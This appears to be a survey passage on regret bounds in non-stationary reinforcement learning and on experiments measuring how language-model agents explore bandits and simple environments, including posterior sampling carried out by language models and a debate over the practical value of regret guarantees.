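Designers rarely know how often an environment will change. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed MASTER, an algorithm that does not require this information. It runs copies of a learning algorithm over different time spans and restarts when the rewards differ too much from the copies' predictions. They claim regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{\ell T}, V^{1/3}T^{2/3}\}$ in most settings, omitting the dependence on the size of the environment.

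Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found that MASTER cannot detect any change in a run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce a difference large enough to cross its threshold. Its regret bound exceeds $T$ until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

In 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues reported that detection in tabular MDPs requires more than $10^{19}$ episodes and that MASTER's proof contains an error. The proof assumes that a certain event has occurred. This assumption changes the probabilities of MASTER's random schedule, but the proof still uses the original ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair the proof. Since they also propose a competing algorithm, an independent check would be useful.

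Their algorithm, DARLING, regularly inserts an episode of random actions, looks for changes in the rewards and transition probabilities, and restarts the learner if it finds one. Its regret matches their lower bound for tabular MDPs, up to logarithmic factors, if the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every relevant part of the environment often enough. The need for random actions makes it unsuitable for environments with traps. For example, the agent has to keep running worn machines to detect whether doing so has become safer or more dangerous.

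### Environments that react

Dynamic regret still assumes that the changes do not depend on what the agent does. This assumption fails when other agents respond to the learning agent's behaviour.

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The second agent cooperates at first and then copies the first agent's previous move. If the first agent always defects, it earns 1,004 over 1,000 rounds. Its regret against the best fixed action is zero, because defecting was the better reply to every move the other agent made. But if the first agent had always cooperated, the second would have too, and the first would have earned 3,000.

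Here the designer can fix the problem by treating the other agent's next move as part of the state. In general, though, the state would have to include everything the other agent remembers and intends, most of which is hidden.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested language models against an opponent of this kind. In each round, the model chose probabilities for two actions, and the environment then gave a loss of 10 to the action the model had made more likely and 0 to the other. Over 20 runs, they could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. A model that commits to one action in every round loses 10 each time, while the better fixed action appears to have lost at most 5 per round on average. But a model that had played that fixed action in every round would also have lost 10 each time, so the benchmark is a result that the fixed action could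 never have achieved against this opponent.

Switching to dynamic regret does not solve the problem. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) considers two arms. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second sometimes becomes better, but an adversary changes it back as soon as the learner notices. A learner that frequently checks the second arm incurs more loss than if it always used the first, while one that rarely checks misses the improvements. No learner can achieve the best rates for both static and dynamic regret against such an adversary.

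### How language models explore unaided

A regret theorem covers only the algorithm in its proof. For a general-purpose language model, researchers mostly have to measure regret instead.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described a bandit in text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one of five arms paid off with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. They tried 32 prompt designs, mostly in 10 or 20 runs of 100 steps each. In a longer test of 500 steps with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best arm for the rest of the run in over 60% of 20 runs. If those runs continued and it never returned to that arm, its regret averaged over all runs would grow by at least 0.12 per step.

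The only configuration that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and an average for each arm, which another program had computed. It earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling, but failed without the computed averages.

Experiments this short cannot test the theorems. For 100 steps with these five arms, the UCB1 bound is about 740, while the largest possible regret is 20.

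Park and colleagues had more positive results in a task that required no exploration, because the model saw the losses of both actions after every round. In most cases, regret appeared to grow sublinearly, though no finite run can show that this trend will continue. When they gave GPT-4o the total past loss of each action and ran it for 500 rounds, its regret on uniformly random losses grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with exponents of 0.60 and 0.52 for two standard algorithms. With an exponent of 0.85, reducing average regret tenfold takes about 4.6 million times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for an exponent of 0.5.

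Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested newer models on a related task. One of four buttons turned red with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.5. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the biased button. The experiment assessed how players gathered evidence separately from how they used it. It did not measure regret, because the presses earned no reward.

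The 46 people in the study each played 100 games and were right about 61% of the time. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. An optimal player would have been right 67.8% of the time. Letting models reason for longer reduced their losses from misinterpreting evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at interpreting the evidence, but every model was worse at choosing presses. These models are older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026, so current agents may explore better.

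### Posterior sampling carried out by a language model

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, do not leave the strategy to the model. They use language models to carry out the steps of PSRL, the posterior sampling algorithm:

1. One model reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one plausible version of the environment.
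2. A second model chooses actions that would be optimal if that version were true.
3. After the episode, a third model updates the summary.

| Task | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same five-armed bandit | 100 steps, 20 trials | Lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling at the best setting |
| RiverSwim with 3 states | Episodes of 6 steps, 40 trials | Linear regret with GPT-4o, sublinear with o1-mini |
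| Lock with a 3-digit code | 8 episodes, 20 trials | Lower regret than other language-model agents |
| The word game Wordle | 6 episodes, 40 trials | Lower regret than other language-model agents |

In RiverSwim, a rival design that showed GPT-4o its earlier episodes found the best policy in just over 25% of trials. In 60% of trials, it settled on the small reward at the near end of the river.

The experiments also show how the assumptions behind PSRL can fail. The theorem requires a random draw from the agent's beliefs, but a language model does not necessarily produce one. At lower temperatures, which make the output less random, the model mostly generated environments in which the most successful arm so far was the best. It then behaved much like a greedy rule, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect its regret to grow linearly in longer runs.

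Realizability failed in a customer service task, where the agent had 20 attempts to solve a customer's problem. GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes, and the true cause was sometimes missing. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, the agent did far better than the other methods it was compared with. But they had to take that cause from the dataset, which a designer cannot do for a new problem.

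Planning was the third difficulty. PSRL still has a regret bound if its planning is only approximately optimal, but the language models' planning got worse as the environment grew. In a larger version of RiverSwim, the problems returned even with the stronger model.

Uncertainty about a large environment is also hard to represent in deep reinforcement learning, and Arumugam and Griffiths call this an open challenge. Most researchers who use neural networks to represent it keep a distribution over the values of actions instead of over whole environments. Those who tried to implement full PSRL had mixed results or tested it only on smaller problems. Researchers also usually cannot check whether the network is able to represent the true values.

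### The dispute over practical relevance

Arumugam and Griffiths think designers should use language models to implement established algorithms, not to replace those algorithms. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) takes a similar position and presents PSRL as one such template. Support for this view comes from experiments, since PSRL's regret bound does not cover the version that runs on language models.

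Chen and colleagues also use theory to guide design. They prove a dynamic regret bound for an idealised agent that learns from recent episodes, adds a bonus for uncertainty and stays close to its existing skills. A real web agent has no list of states on which to run this algorithm, so they built a simpler program that checks which actions the current page allows before it chooses one. With the same learned skills, the average success rate rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. On changed sites with pop-ups, it rose only from 17.8% to 20.0%, so most of the drop in success caused by the changes remained. The improvement supports the design but does not test the theorem, which concerns a different agent.

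Theory can also correctly predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Drago and colleagues gave UCBVI smaller bonuses, which lowered the leading term of its regret bound by a fifth but lowered its measured regret in RiverSwim by much more.

By contrast, Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that a bound should be informative for realistic run lengths, and that MASTER's bound is useless for most practical applications. In their bandit simulations, methods that use standard tests for change consistently outperformed MASTER. They call for tighter bounds and have since proved new ones, so they do not reject regret theory itself.

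Guiomar and colleagues object to judging agents by overall performance, because it mixes how well an agent gathers evidence with how well it uses that evidence, so agents with different weaknesses can get the same score. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that total reward was too noisy to separate good explorers from bad ones in experiments of the size they could run, so they counted how often a model permanently stopped choosing the best arm.

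The two sides disagree less about whether regret bounds help with design than about whether they provide assurance. A designer can try an exploration bonus in a simulator and keep it if it works, regardless of the constant in its regret bound. Someone deciding whether an agent may control dangerous equipment cannot safely test for rare disasters this way. They need an informative guarantee before the agent starts, and the upper bounds for large environments rarely provide one.

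Lower bounds apply to real systems more directly than upper bounds do because they hold for every algorithm, including those that run on neural networks. In Kosoy's example, where one of two actions is fatal, a language model's worst-case regret is no better than a coin toss's unless its training or instructions contain information about which action is fatal.
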